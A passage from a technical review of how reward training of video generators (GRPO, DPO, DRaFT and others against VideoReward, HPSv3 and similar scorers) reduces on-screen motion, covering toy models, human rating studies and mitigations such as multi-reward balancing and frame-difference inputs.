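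| DRaFT-1, CogVideoX-2b | Composite | +19% | +0.02 |
| DRaFT-1, CogVideoX-2b | VideoScore | −42% | +0.01 |
| DRaFT-1, CogVideoX-2b | RAFT flow | −88% | −0.01 |

In five of the six cases where motion fell, the match with the text improved at least slightly. A developer who tracked only the reward and CLIP-T would have had no reason to stop optimising. The VLM judge's scores also did not reflect the loss of motion during latent optimisation.

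The DRaFT-1 figures for UniVideo cover only edits that had real motion to begin with. The composite reduced motion by 61% on those edits, but by 28% across all the sources. Leaving out clips that barely moved is reasonable, because they have little motion to lose. But selecting clips with high initial motion can itself produce a drop if some of them were high by chance. This probably isn't the main cause of the 61% drop, since training on Li, Gao and colleagues' own motion-aware reward changed motion on the same clips by only 1%.

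The bigger concern is that the 61% appears to be an average over just six videos, so its exact size means little. Li, Gao and colleagues report that their reward kept more motion than the composite on every source in this subset, with a one-sided sign test giving $p = 0.016$. A result of six sources out of six would give that value, since $(1/2)^6 \approx 0.016$.

For CogVideoX-2b, the RAFT-flow reward reduced motion on all eight sources, which would happen less than 1% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely. The VideoScore reward reduced it on seven, which is weaker evidence because a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

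The composite's 19% increase in motion on CogVideoX-2b is the exception. The same reward preferred a motion-reduced copy in 97% of ladders on the VE-Bench edits, and optimising against it removed most of UniVideo's motion. Selecting the best of several ordinary UniVideo outputs produced no comparable loss either. VideoScore, whose overall ratings hardly changed along the ladder, cut motion on CogVideoX-2b by 42%. A scorer's capture rate can reveal a bias that training might exploit, but in these experiments it poorly predicted how much motion a particular generator would lose.

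## Why does the loss vary so much between training setups?

Training against similar rewards has removed nearly all of a generator's motion in some runs and none in others. The best-supported explanation is that some runs raise the reward much further than others. Two GRPO runs kept their motion, but their reward barely rose, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it rises further. The size of the increase can't explain all the variation, though, because one latent reward increased motion, and three training methods gave very different results with the same reward. The roles of the reference model, CFG and the range of motion among samples are less clear, since most comparisons change several things at once.

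### How a small bias becomes a large loss

Suppose that, across a generator's clips for one prompt, the natural logarithm of motion, $m$, follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. About two-thirds of the clips then have between 61% and 165% of the median motion. Suppose also that the reward depends only on $m$ and falls by $b = 0.3$ for each unit increase in $m$. Halving the motion then raises the reward by 0.21. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would be expected to pick the slower clip 55% of the time, so the bias is mild.

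With the formula for the ideal trained generator, the new distribution of log-motion is

$$\pi^*(m) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{b\,m}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-\mu+b\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The spread stays the same, but the mean shifts by $-b\sigma^2/\beta$, which is $-0.3 \cdot 0.25/\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Shift in mean log-motion | Median motion, compared with before | KL divergence from the reference |
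|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.075 | 93% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.75 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | −1.5 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | −3.75 | 2% | 28 |

The bias is the same in every row. The last row should not be taken literally, because its typical clip lies 7.5 standard deviations below the reference model's mean, and neither the normal distribution nor a real reward model is likely to remain accurate that far from the mean.

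The shift also grows with the square of $\sigma$, so a generator whose clips vary twice as much in motion loses four times as much log-motion under the same reward.

Dynamic Degree can make such a shift look more complete than it is. In the worst text-to-video run, the share of clips above the threshold fell from 54% to 3%, which in this model takes a shift of about two standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the median clip still has 36% of its old motion. The spread across a whole set of prompts is probably wider, and with $\sigma = 1$ the median clip would have 13%.

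GRPO divides each clip's reward, measured relative to the group mean, by the group's standard deviation, so even the size of the bias can stop mattering. Four clips that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get the same advantages as four clips whose scores are spaced a hundred times as far apart.

In the toy model, dividing the reward by a standard deviation $s$ weakens the tie to the reference from $\beta$ to $s\beta$. If the clips differ only in motion, then $s = b\sigma$ and the mean shifts by $-\sigma/\beta$, which doesn't depend on the bias $b$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the median motion falls below 1% of its old value whether the reward drops by 0.3 or 0.003 per unit.

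Real clips also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect. If those other differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 in the score, motion accounts for about 6% of the variance within a group, but this rises to 90% if training reduces that standard deviation to 0.05. A bias that hardly matters at the start could therefore dominate later, although no published run appears to have measured these shares.

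Dividing by the group's own standard deviation doesn't explain the worst loss, however. In their video runs, Choi and colleagues subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.2, the four clips above get advantages between −0.075 and 0.075 and have little influence. A bias can still build up if it points the same way for many prompts. The run with the worst loss also had no penalty for moving away from the reference model ($\beta = 0$), so the formula puts no limit on the shift.

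### Some runs barely raised the reward

In the comparison by Li, Liang and colleagues, training Wan2.1-1.3B using DanceGRPO with VideoReward left Dynamic Degree almost unchanged. The reward scores hardly changed either, so this run isn't a clear counterexample to the loss of motion. The table compares it with two runs by Choi and colleagues on the same generator.

| Training method | VideoReward motion quality | HPSv3 | Dynamic Degree |
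|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.29 → 0.30 | not given | 56.94 → 58.33 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.35 → 0.27 | 1.85 → 1.62 | 54.17 → 55.56 |
| Velocity matching, with the optical-flow reward | 0.35 → 1.86 | 1.85 → 10.90 | 54.17 → 75.00 |

DanceGRPO's visual-quality score fell slightly, from 3.45 to 3.41, while text alignment rose from −1.91 to −1.17. Choi and colleagues quote the scores after training from a later version of Li, Liang and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is a little indirect. Flow-GRPO lowered both scores in the table. Neither run is evidence that a generator keeps its motion when VideoReward's scores rise substantially.

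More computation doesn't always mean more optimisation. Choi and colleagues estimate that the DanceGRPO run took about 6,171 GPU-hours, compared with 525 for theirs, yet it had only a small effect. One possible reason is noise in the updates. GRPO trains each denoising step towards the particular random step that the sampler took, while velocity matching trains towards the finished clip.

Choi and colleagues' derivation implies that, with 16 equal steps and a constant noise scale of 0.5, this randomness has a standard deviation of about 1.8 per latent value halfway through sampling. The ordinary velocity target has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if the latents have unit variance. The noise averages out over many clips, but it slows learning. Improvement is still possible, since DanceGRPO substantially raised the motion-quality score on HunyuanVideo.

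Li, Liang and colleagues' own method, which uses a VLM judge as the reward, also preserved motion on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. Dynamic Degree rose from 52.78 to 56.94, which means three more clips were classed as dynamic. VBench Total rose by only 0.6 points, so this may be another case of light optimisation.

These results fit the idea that motion loss depends on optimisation pressure, but they don't isolate its effect. A proper test would train one generator on VideoReward with several methods and compare motion at equal reward scores.

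### Selection is limited to what the generator already makes

Best-of-N selection uses a reward without changing the generator. It samples $N$ clips and keeps the one with the highest score. When Li, Gao and colleagues applied it to ordinary UniVideo edits, they saw no motion drift comparable to that from fine-tuning.

The toy model shows why selection is milder. If the score depends only on motion, the highest-scoring of eight clips is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean in log-motion, which leaves about half the usual motion. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection from the original generator is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.2 for eight clips, close to the value in the row for $\beta = 0.1$. Reaching the divergence in the row for $\beta = 0.02$ would take trillions of clips per prompt.

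GRPO also starts by selecting among a few clips, but then it changes the generator and selects again. If the first round makes slower clips more common, the second round selects from clips that are already slower. Ninety rounds can therefore produce clips far slower than any in the original samples.

A loss of half the motion would still have been easy to see in the editing test, so other factors must have kept the loss smaller. The composite reward measures more than motion, and its correlation with the amount of motion was −0.32 across the original VE-Bench edits. If the same correlation held among eight candidates for one edit, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the selected clip would keep about 80% of the usual motion.

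The candidates may also have contained similar amounts of motion. Average frame differences for the eight VE-Bench editing models ranged only from 0.04 to 0.09, and none of the ordinary outputs resembled the artificially frozen copies. Li, Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the candidates they sampled, which seems right.

Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment comes closest to a controlled test of the effect of the range of motion. Motion fell much less with motion-matched pairs than with ordinary ones. However, the experiment used human labels and fixed pairs, and no published experiment seems to have varied the range of motion within GRPO groups while keeping the reward the same.

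### Three training methods with the same reward

Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels, the image-to-video generator, with three methods, using the same reward mixture each time. Motion fell with DiffusionNFT and RAM but rose with their own method.

All three methods train the velocity towards well-scored clips, but each treats departure from an earlier model differently:

- RAM pulls the velocity back towards the frozen reference model, with a fixed strength of 1.
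- DiffusionNFT compares the velocity with that of a running average of the generator's recent weights. For poorly scored and average clips it pulls towards this average, but for clips more than half a standard deviation above their group's mean it pushes away.
- Choi and colleagues' own method, in its default form, has no such term.

The only method with an explicit tie to the reference lost motion, while the only one without a tie gained it. Based on the toy model, we would expect the opposite if nothing else differed. But the methods also scale rewards differently, and the reward mixture may not strongly favour either outcome.

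A rough calculation supports the second point. With the mixture's weights applied to text alignment, motion quality and one HPSv3 score, the combined gain was about 1.18 for DiffusionNFT, 1.11 for RAM and 1.01 for Choi and colleagues' method. This leaves out the second HPSv3 score, which has a weight of only 0.1. The optical-flow term has a weight of 0.7, so an advantage of 0.24 on its scale of 0 to 1 would close the largest gap between methods. Two generators could therefore get nearly the same total reward with very different amounts of motion, and small differences between methods could determine which outcome training reaches.

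The flow term on SkyReels is highest at 5 pixels per frame, so it also discourages fast motion. A clip at 10 pixels per frame would gain reward by slowing to 5. Some of the loss of motion could therefore come from the term that was meant to prevent it.

Tests of the anchor to the reference model are limited. On Wan2.1, Choi and colleagues compared training with no anchor, an anchor to the unguided reference and an anchor to the guided reference, all with the flow reward. The run with the guided anchor had a Dynamic Degree of 70.83, compared with 75.00 for the default run, but the two runs also differed in training data and reward scaling. An experiment that varies only the anchor's strength, using a reward known to suppress motion, is still missing.

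### Guidance moves the starting point

None of the three methods used CFG when generating the test clips. The untrained models' scores depend heavily on it, and in opposite directions.

| Generator | Untrained, no CFG | Untrained, with CFG | DiffusionNFT | RAM | Choi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 54.17 | 65.28 | 63.89 | 61.11 | 75.00 |
| SkyReels | 64.63 | 47.97 | 47.56 | 51.22 | 72.36 |

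On both generators, DiffusionNFT and RAM ended within about four points of the untrained model with CFG. This may be because reward training teaches a generator to make, without guidance, clips like those it makes with guidance. CFG alone also raises the motion-quality and HPSv3 scores on both generators. If this explanation is right, part of the loss on SkyReels is a side effect of becoming more like guided output, not the result of a reward for stillness. Four results are too few to establish that, and Choi and colleagues' own method doesn't fit the pattern.

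The choice of baseline can reverse the result. At SkyReels' native resolution, with somewhat different reward settings, the method reached 49.19, which is 10.6 points above the guided model but 4.9 points below the unguided one. The second difference is only about one standard error.

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) can't explain the near-total losses of motion, since a Dynamic Degree of 2.78 on Wan2.1 is far below both baselines. It could matter for smaller changes, but testing that would require runs that differ only in whether they were trained with guidance.

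### A latent reward that increased motion

Some reward training has increased motion without an explicit motion term. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. Its method, process reward feedback learning (PRFL), builds a reward model from the first eight layers of a video generator. This model scores noisy latents at any stage of denoising, and training back-propagates the score through one denoising step.

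Professional annotators labelled generated portrait videos for physical plausibility and for deformed bodies or objects. A clip counted as good only if it was acceptable on both. The labels didn't require much movement, so a nearly still portrait could pass. Yet on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 text-to-video model at 720p, Dynamic Degree rose from 61.11 to 84.72 on VBench and from 25 to 81 on an in-house test of 100 prompts.

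PRFL alternates each reward update with an update on real portrait videos, so the extra motion doesn't come only from the reward. The 480p comparisons show how much the real-video updates matter.

| Training | In-house Dynamic Degree | VBench Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 68.06 |
| Real videos only | 44 | 62.50 |
| PRFL, reward on the first third of denoising | 51 | 48.61 |
| PRFL, reward on the middle third | 51 | 76.39 |
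| PRFL, reward on the last third | 44 | 58.33 |
| PRFL, reward on all stages | 68 | 76.39 |

Training on real videos alone produced 22 of the 46 points gained on the in-house test. When the reward was applied only to the last third of denoising, where ReFL and DRaFT normally apply it, the score was no higher than with real videos alone.

The three restricted runs use the same reward model and generator, so they are good evidence that the stage at which training applies a reward can change the result. The gap between the first and middle thirds on VBench is 20 clips out of 72, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the in-house scores for those two runs are identical, so the effect depends on the prompts. Perhaps training moved all clips towards the level of motion in the portrait videos, which would raise a low starting score and lower a high one. Mi and colleagues didn't test this.

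They also fine-tuned on existing clips, giving more weight to those that VideoReward's motion-quality head scored highly. The in-house score reached 60, compared with 44 for fine-tuning on real videos without this weighting, so using this head doesn't always suppress motion. Here the generator could only learn to imitate existing clips, and couldn't search for slower ones that the head might score even higher.

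Su and colleagues adapted the frozen-reward approach to Wan2.1-1.3B, again computing the training loss on existing videos, but this time motion fell sharply. The two studies differ in generator size, labels and training videos. The labels are a plausible cause, because Su and colleagues used the VideoDPO pairs, which were also associated with less motion in direct DPO training, but no experiment has changed the labels alone.

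### Leaving the reward model's training data

Su and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call distributional escape. A reward model learns from a limited set of clips. As training changes the generator, its clips can become unlike any in that set, and the reward model's high scores for them then mean little.

In one set of samples from a run with a frozen reward, the reward model's features for real and generated latents hardly overlapped. Only 1.3% of a latent's nearest neighbours belonged to the other group. Real latents had scores across the whole range, while generated ones clustered beyond its high-scoring end.

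The generated latents also became more alike. Su and colleagues measured the spread of the generated and real latents separately, using the distance from a latent to its ten nearest neighbours in the same group, then divided the generated spread by the real one. This ratio fell from 1.16 before training to 0.76 after 500 steps and 0.74 after 1,000.

These measurements support the idea that the generator began producing unfamiliar outputs, but they don't show that this caused the loss of motion. Nearly all of the contraction happened in the first 500 steps, while Dynamic Degree fell faster in the second 500. The separation between generated and real latents is also weak evidence on its own, since it may have existed before any reward training. In this design, the reward model shares layers with the generator, so training can change both the clips and how the reward model computes their features.

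In two runs, Su and colleagues kept refitting the reward model on the generator's latest clips, yet motion still collapsed after an early rise. A lack of recent examples can't be the full cause of that collapse, which makes the explanation less convincing.

The early rise is less certain than the fall. Neither run's peak Dynamic Degree corresponds to a whole number of moving clips out of 72, although the later scores do. The slower run's 77.78 at step 400 does, but it is only seven clips above the starting point, which could be chance. The fall is clear, because the final scores correspond to 12 and 14 moving clips, down from 49.

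Su and colleagues attribute the loss of motion to constant pressure to raise the reward score. The generator's target score was 0.9, but the reward model gave both real and generated clips about 0.55, so the training loss kept pushing for a higher score at every step. A version trained from the same starting point, but without that pressure once a generated clip matched a real one, had a Dynamic Degree of 69.44 after 100 updates, compared with 56.94 for the fixed target. The nine-clip difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

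The learning rates support the same explanation. The two collapsing runs differed only in learning rate, which was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the faster run and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the slower one. If both trained only the reward model for their first 200 steps, as the slower run did, the faster run collapsed between 200 and 250 generator updates and the slower one between 200 and 550. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives 0.0010–0.00125 for the faster run and 0.0004–0.0011 for the slower one. These ranges overlap, so the results fit a collapse that depends on the total size of the updates, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test this closely.

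Changing the preference data didn't prevent the loss of motion. Su and colleagues resumed the slower run from step 300 with VisionReward's motion pairs, and a hundred steps later Dynamic Degree was 47.22, compared with 77.78 on the original pairs. Annotators can prefer clean, stable motion without wanting more of it, which may be why the motion labels didn't help.

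## Do human viewers notice and mind the missing motion?

People readily notice when a clip stutters and nearly always prefer the smooth original. Reward training produces something closer to smooth but slower motion, and it is much less certain that people mind that. There seems to be no published study in which people judged how much a text-to-video generator's clips move before and after training on a learned preference reward.

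### People reject the copies that scorers favour

The best-controlled human comparison is again about video editing. Li, Gao and colleagues recruited 25 raters through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and collected 500 votes on 100 pairs of clips, five per pair. The pairs came from 30 source videos, 20 edited with an in-house editor and 10 with the VE-Bench editing models. Raters read the editing instruction, watched the two clips side by side in random order for at least five seconds each, and answered the question "Which video better executes the instruction". They could prefer either clip clearly or somewhat, or say that the two were about the same. Votes of "about the same" weren't counted.

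All raters spoke fluent English and had at least 100 earlier submissions with 95% approval. They all passed two attention checks, one with a black screen and one with a clip scrambled by noise.

| Original compared with | Pairs | Votes for the original | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 copy | 30 | 96% | 92–98% |
| Hold-4 copy | 30 | 98% | 94–99% |
| Copy with another video's motion | 30 | 100% | 97–100% |
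| Second genuine edit (control) | 10 | 62% | 48–74% |

Li, Gao and colleagues made the copies in the third row by warping the first frame of the original along the optical flow of an unrelated video. These copies move, but the motion doesn't belong to the scene. In the control pairs, both clips were genuine outputs of the editor, and the votes are consistent with no preference.

The intervals treat all votes as independent, but five people judged each pair, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. This hardly matters when the result is so lopsided. The interval for hold-2 is consistent with about 150 counted votes. If 96% of those went to the original, six went to the copy. Winning a pair takes three votes, so the copy can have won at most two of the 30 pairs.

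Raters usually judged the stuttering copy worse, even though the question didn't mention motion. If the instruction is to change the colour of a coat, the copy follows it as well as the original does, so raters could have called the two about the same, but they seldom did. However, small differences are easy to spot between two otherwise identical clips, and the study doesn't show how many people would object to the copy if they saw it alone.

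A bigger limitation is that raters saw no frozen or smoothly slowed copies. The 96% mainly measures dislike of stutter, so it is weak evidence of how viewers would react to a generator that has learned to make smooth, slow clips.

### How often scorers agree with people

Li, Gao and colleagues then checked how often each scorer gave the higher score to the clip that the majority of raters chose, excluding tied scores. Random guessing would match the majority 50% of the time. Because the majority almost always chose the original, each scorer's agreement rate is close to the share of pairs in which it scored the original higher.

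| Scorer | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Another video's motion | Combined, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, overall | 53% | 47% | 63% | 53% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 33% | 44% | 59% | 46% |
| Composite reward | 23% | 13% | 60% | 32% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality head | 20% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| Motion-aware reward | 90% | 93% | 77% | 87% |

With about 90 pairs, the standard error is roughly 5 points, so the combined results for VideoReward and VideoScore are indistinguishable from chance. The motion-quality head is well below chance, meaning it consistently gives the higher score to the clip people reject. The last row shows Li, Gao and colleagues' own reward model. They trained it on hold copies but not on borrowed motion, so its 77% on borrowed motion is the more informative figure.

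The combined column has a small inconsistency, which doesn't change the ranking. It should cover only the 90 pairs with altered copies, and the motion-aware reward's 87% fits those pairs (it would be 82% over all 100). But the motion head's three results average 20%, and adding the ten control pairs gives the column's 23%. VideoReward's 53% also fits all 100 pairs.

Flicker from older editing models, which freezing removes, was suggested earlier as a reason for the motion head's behaviour, but it can't fully explain these results. The head disagreed with people on about 24 of the 30 hold-2 pairs, and only ten of the 30 came from the VE-Bench models. At least about 14 of the disagreements must therefore involve the in-house editor.

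Flicker remains a plausible cause, since the in-house editor's clips may flicker too. The head scored the copy with borrowed motion higher in 70% of pairs. That copy moves but should flicker little, because it is a single warped frame. A head that simply rewarded stillness would be less likely to score it higher.

### Why annotators still choose slow clips

The Prolific participants faced a different choice from Wu and colleagues' annotators, who preferred clean, slow clips. In the Prolific pairs, the stuttering copy had the same content as the original and no advantage over it, while the slow clips that the annotators chose often had fewer faults. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

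Suppose a viewer gives a clip one point for natural movement and subtracts two for a deformed limb. With no change in taste, this viewer prefers a clean moving clip to a still copy of it, by 1 to 0, and a clean still clip to a moving one with a deformed limb, by 0 to −1.

The instructions probably contributed too. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency when choosing between clips. None of these criteria directly covers the amount of motion, although a still clip should lose on text alignment if the prompt asks for a cartwheel. Two annotators labelled each pair and a reviewer corrected mistakes, but these checks don't help when nobody is judging the amount of motion.

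The pattern also appears in other labels. Wu and colleagues point to a table in the VisionReward paper in which human preference falls as objects move more and rises with temporal smoothness. VisionReward learns how to weight its criteria from such preferences, which may be why it favoured still copies in Wu and colleagues' test.

People may just choose the clip with fewer visible faults, and stutter is a fault, like a deformed hand. This simpler explanation fits both results, and if it's right, neither shows that viewers value movement for its own sake. Showing people a clean clip next to a smoothly slowed copy would help settle this. Li, Gao and colleagues made such copies and ran the scorers on them, but didn't include them in the human study.

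### People want motion that fits

Viewers do not seem to rate edits higher simply because they contain more movement. Across the 120 original VE-Bench edits, Li, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.09 between the amount of motion and human quality ratings ($p = 0.31$). The 95% interval, about −0.26 to 0.09, rules out a strong positive relationship.

The averages for individual editing models show the same thing. The two whose clips moved most, TokenFlow and Text2Video-Zero, had almost equal amounts of motion (11.7 and 11.1), but TokenFlow had the highest average rating of the eight models (5.70) and Text2Video-Zero the lowest (2.94).

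Human ratings correlated much more strongly with how well the motion matched the source video (+0.40) than with the amount of motion (−0.09). The second correlation is indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the amount of motion alone is a poor guide to what people like. This result does not support the stronger conclusion by Li, Gao and colleagues that a reward for raw motion would work against human judgements of quality.

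As with the scorers, a correlation across different clips can't show how ratings would change if one clip slowed down. Text-to-video generation also has no source clip to match. The nearest equivalent is the prompt, which might describe a sprint or a vase on a table.

People can welcome more motion when it comes with better quality. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned text-to-video models on real clips chosen for their influence on motion, without a reward model. Dynamic Degree and motion smoothness both rose, and people preferred the fine-tuned models' videos to the base model's in 74.1% of comparisons. Because both measures improved, the experiment can't show which of them people were responding to.

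### Human ratings of trained generators

In several studies, people compared trained text-to-video generators, but few of these studies included the most relevant comparison, between a generator that lost motion and the same generator before reward optimisation.

Wu and colleagues came fairly close to answering this question. They used 128 prompts that call for difficult motion and asked participants separately about text alignment, visual quality, temporal consistency and the amount of motion. DenseDPO, which combines motion-matched pairs with a separate preference label for each second of video, clearly beat DPO on ordinary pairs for the amount of motion and roughly tied with it on the rest. People therefore noticed a difference in motion that looks modest on VBench's automatic measure, Dynamic Degree, which was 85.38 for DenseDPO and 80.25 for ordinary DPO on these prompts.

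In another comparison, a generator trained on motion-matched pairs with one label per clip beat ordinary DPO on motion but lost on the other three questions. Wu and colleagues didn't ask which clip people preferred overall, which would have shown how viewers weighed this trade-off. They also compared the pretrained generator with DenseDPO but not with ordinary DPO. Their study shows that viewers notice when a clip has less motion, but not how much they mind.

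Yang and colleagues did ask raters about overall preference. They collected ratings on 100 groups of clips, comparing their own method, McSc, with VideoDPO and ordinary fine-tuning. McSc won on instruction following, motion, visual quality and overall preference. The motion result agrees with the automatic scores on VideoCrafter2, where McSc had a higher Dynamic Degree (43.26) than either of the other methods.

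The method won on every criterion, so we can't tell how much motion contributed to its overall win. It is also unclear what raters were judging, since the chart calls the criterion "motion dynamic" and the text calls it motion quality. The comparison didn't include the untrained generator.

It was part of a small study by Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*. Their method, cIPO, adds noise to a real video, has the generator reconstruct it, and treats the real video as the preferred clip in the pair. Annotators chose the best of four outputs on each of six criteria, and a majority vote decided each sample. For motion dynamics, the shares were:

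| Generator | Share of samples won | Implied number out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.9% | 2 |
| DenseDPO | 6.9% | 2 |
| DPO | 20.7% | 6 |
| cIPO | 65.5% | 19 |

Plain DPO beat the pretrained model here, the opposite of what we would expect if training had suppressed motion. The paper's standard DPO baseline uses labels from VideoReward, so training on that scorer may have improved motion in human viewers' judgment. However, the paper tests several versions of DPO and doesn't specify which one the annotators saw.

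The vote counts are also very small. If DPO and the pretrained model were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. A third model won the other 21 samples, so those votes don't show which of these two is better. Liu, Kong and colleagues don't define motion dynamics or report Dynamic Degree for any of the models, so it isn't clear that DPO reduced the amount of motion.

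*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) describes a much larger study. Its method trains Wan2.1-1.3B by back-propagating from a frozen vision-language model's answers to questions about each clip. Sixteen annotators each compared the trained generator with the base model on 600 pairs, from 200 prompts with three random seeds each. They preferred the trained generator in 29% of the 9,600 judgements and the base model in 17%, and called the rest ties.

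The annotators judged only whether a clip matched its prompt, including the actions described. A generator that froze everything would probably have done badly, but one that performed the same actions more slowly could have done well. The paper also gives win rates for motion quality, but those come from VideoReward, whose motion head is one of the scorers in doubt.

### Ratings before and after training

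*PhyMotion* (2026), which fine-tuned the Causal Forcing generator to make human movement more physically plausible, comes closest to a direct test. Three annotators judged the pacing of 250 clips generated before fine-tuning and 250 generated after it, labelling the motion as too fast or jittery, appropriate for the requested action, or too slow. The share of clips labelled too slow rose from 3% to 8%.

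If each clip counts once, the increase is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. But the slowdown is small, and most clips kept enough motion to satisfy the annotators. The reward was also a structured measure of 3D body movement, not a model trained on human preferences, so the result can't be carried over to VideoReward or HPSv3.

*TAGRPO* (2026) did use HPSv3, but to train an image-to-video generator, Wan 2.2. People rated its clips from 1 to 5 for dynamic quality, and the average rose from 3.28 before training to 3.39 after. The scale covers how natural, fluid and realistic the motion is, but not how much there is, so a clip with one gentle, well-made movement could get a high mark. The result is mild evidence that reward training doesn't have to make motion look worse, but little evidence about how it affects the amount of motion.

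### What a sound study would need

A sound study would show people clips from the same generator before and after reward training, with the same prompts, seeds, guidance and clip length. The runs by Choi and colleagues would suit this, because in one of them nearly all the clips fell below the motion threshold while the VBench Overall score rose. If viewers preferred those clips to the ones made before reward training, the loss of motion would matter less than Dynamic Degree suggests.

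Most of the prompts should call for action. A still clip is a good response to a prompt for a mountain lake, so too many such prompts would hide the loss of motion. A smaller group of prompts for quiet scenes would be useful as a control, because raters who prefer the livelier clip for those too may just be rewarding movement.

Researchers need to ask viewers about the amount of motion separately from its quality. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) has a good basic design, with hidden method names, random order and separate questions on motion, fidelity to the starting image, text alignment and overall preference. But its motion question combines amount and realism in the phrase "most dynamic and realistic motion", so a viewer who finds one clip more dynamic and another more realistic has no good answer. The pacing question in *PhyMotion*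 is better because viewers judge whether the movement suits the requested action and can say that there is too much or too little.

Asking viewers which clip they prefer overall is just as important. Without that question, a study can show that viewers notice the loss of motion, but not that they would give up some sharpness or accept more distorted limbs to get it back. Studies should also show some clips on their own, since most people don't watch generated video next to a version of the same scene with more motion.

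The number of prompts matters more than the number of votes. The 9,600 judgements in *Diffusion-DRF* gave the trained generator a lead of 12 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 19 after allowing for repeated prompts and annotators. That interval is about five times as wide as it would be if every judgement were independent, so the study was only as precise as one with about 350 independent judgements. Detecting a 60–40 preference with 80% probability takes about 200 independent comparisons, so a study of motion should use at least a couple of hundred prompts rather than 29.

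## Which changes to the reward or the training keep motion, and at what cost?

Developers have tried four main ways to keep clips moving: balancing several rewards against each other, giving the reward model a direct measurement of change between frames, refitting the reward model as the generator changes, and reweighting preference pairs. The frame-difference approach has been tested most carefully, but only in video editing. In text-to-video generation, refitting the reward model raised motion above its starting level but lowered image quality. Rewarding movement directly is simpler than any of these, but a generator can increase this reward by shaking the picture.

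### Balancing several rewards

Meituan trained LongCat-Video with GRPO on four rewards at once. Two are the HPSv3 scores described earlier, and the others score motion quality and agreement with the prompt. Each reward $k$ gives clip $i$ its own advantage $A_{k,i}$, and the update uses the weighted sum

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i},$$

with all four weights set to 1.

With HPSv3 as the only reward, clips drifted towards stillness, and Meituan's developers report that the motion reward counteracted this. If a slower clip has an advantage of +0.4 on one HPSv3 score and +0.1 on the other, its advantages on motion quality and text alignment must add up to less than −0.5 for training to make such clips rarer. So at least one reward has to fall clearly when motion does, and adding rewards that ignore motion doesn't remove the pull towards stillness.

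A mixture of rewards can easily fail this condition. When Choi and colleagues combined HPSv3 with VideoReward's motion-quality and text-alignment heads, Dynamic Degree still fell to 5.56.

Meituan's motion model also started as VideoReward, whose public motion-quality head scored a motion-reduced copy highest in 98% of ladders of edited clips. Both results can be right, because Meituan trained the model further on its own labels. In its human evaluations, the company counts prolonged stillness and excessive jitter as motion-quality faults. If the annotators who labelled the reward data used a similar definition, the retrained model would have learned to give still clips lower scores.

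Meituan also converted the clips to greyscale, both for training the motion model and for scoring, because the model was biased towards certain colours. The validation loss then started to rise later than with colour clips, which suggests less overfitting. But removing colour doesn't change how much a clip moves, so this step probably did little to reduce any bias towards still clips. The new labels are a more plausible reason for the difference.

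The type of clip may also matter. On text-to-video output, the public head scored the original clip above a copy with held frames 72% of the time, so the head may have been a reasonable starting point for a strong text-to-video generator.

The training set-up may also have limited the loss of motion. Each of Meituan's groups contains four clips that start from the same noise, and only one of the first six denoising steps adds fresh noise. These clips probably differ less in motion than clips from independent noise would, and in the toy model above, the loss grows with the square of the spread in motion within a group. Training also lasted only about 500 updates and included a small KL penalty. However, the run with HPSv3 alone drifted towards stillness, presumably with the same sampling, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

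The evidence that the motion reward preserves motion is thin. Meituan shows frames from a few clips but reports no measurement of motion for either run. Its human ratings compare the finished model with competitors, not with its own earlier version. In image-to-video generation, LongCat-Video rated lowest of four models for motion quality, at 3.59 out of 5 against 3.80 for the best. The motion reward plausibly helped, but this evidence doesn't show how much motion it preserved.

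### Giving the reward model motion as an input

A linear probe could barely distinguish mildly altered clips from originals in the base reward model that Li, Gao and colleagues built for video editing. They therefore gave the model the differences between consecutive frames as a second input:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ holds the colour values of frame $t$. The tanh function leaves small differences almost unchanged and compresses large ones. $\Delta_t$ is zero where nothing changes. Computing it takes a subtraction per pixel and doesn't require an optical-flow network. The model merges features from these differences with those from the ordinary frames at the fourth block of its transformer, so all later blocks can use both.

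They then trained the model with a Bradley–Terry loss on two kinds of pair. In the first, the original edit should score higher than a hold-2, hold-4 or frozen copy. In the second, it should score higher than a copy with fake motion, which they made by shifting each frame at random by up to 6 pixels along each axis and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. Without the fake-motion pairs, the model could satisfy the loss by giving a high score to any change between frames.

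Training on these pairs alone could make the model worse at scoring the other qualities people like in an edit. A third loss term, the distillation anchor, prevents this by keeping the model's scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of a frozen copy of the base model.

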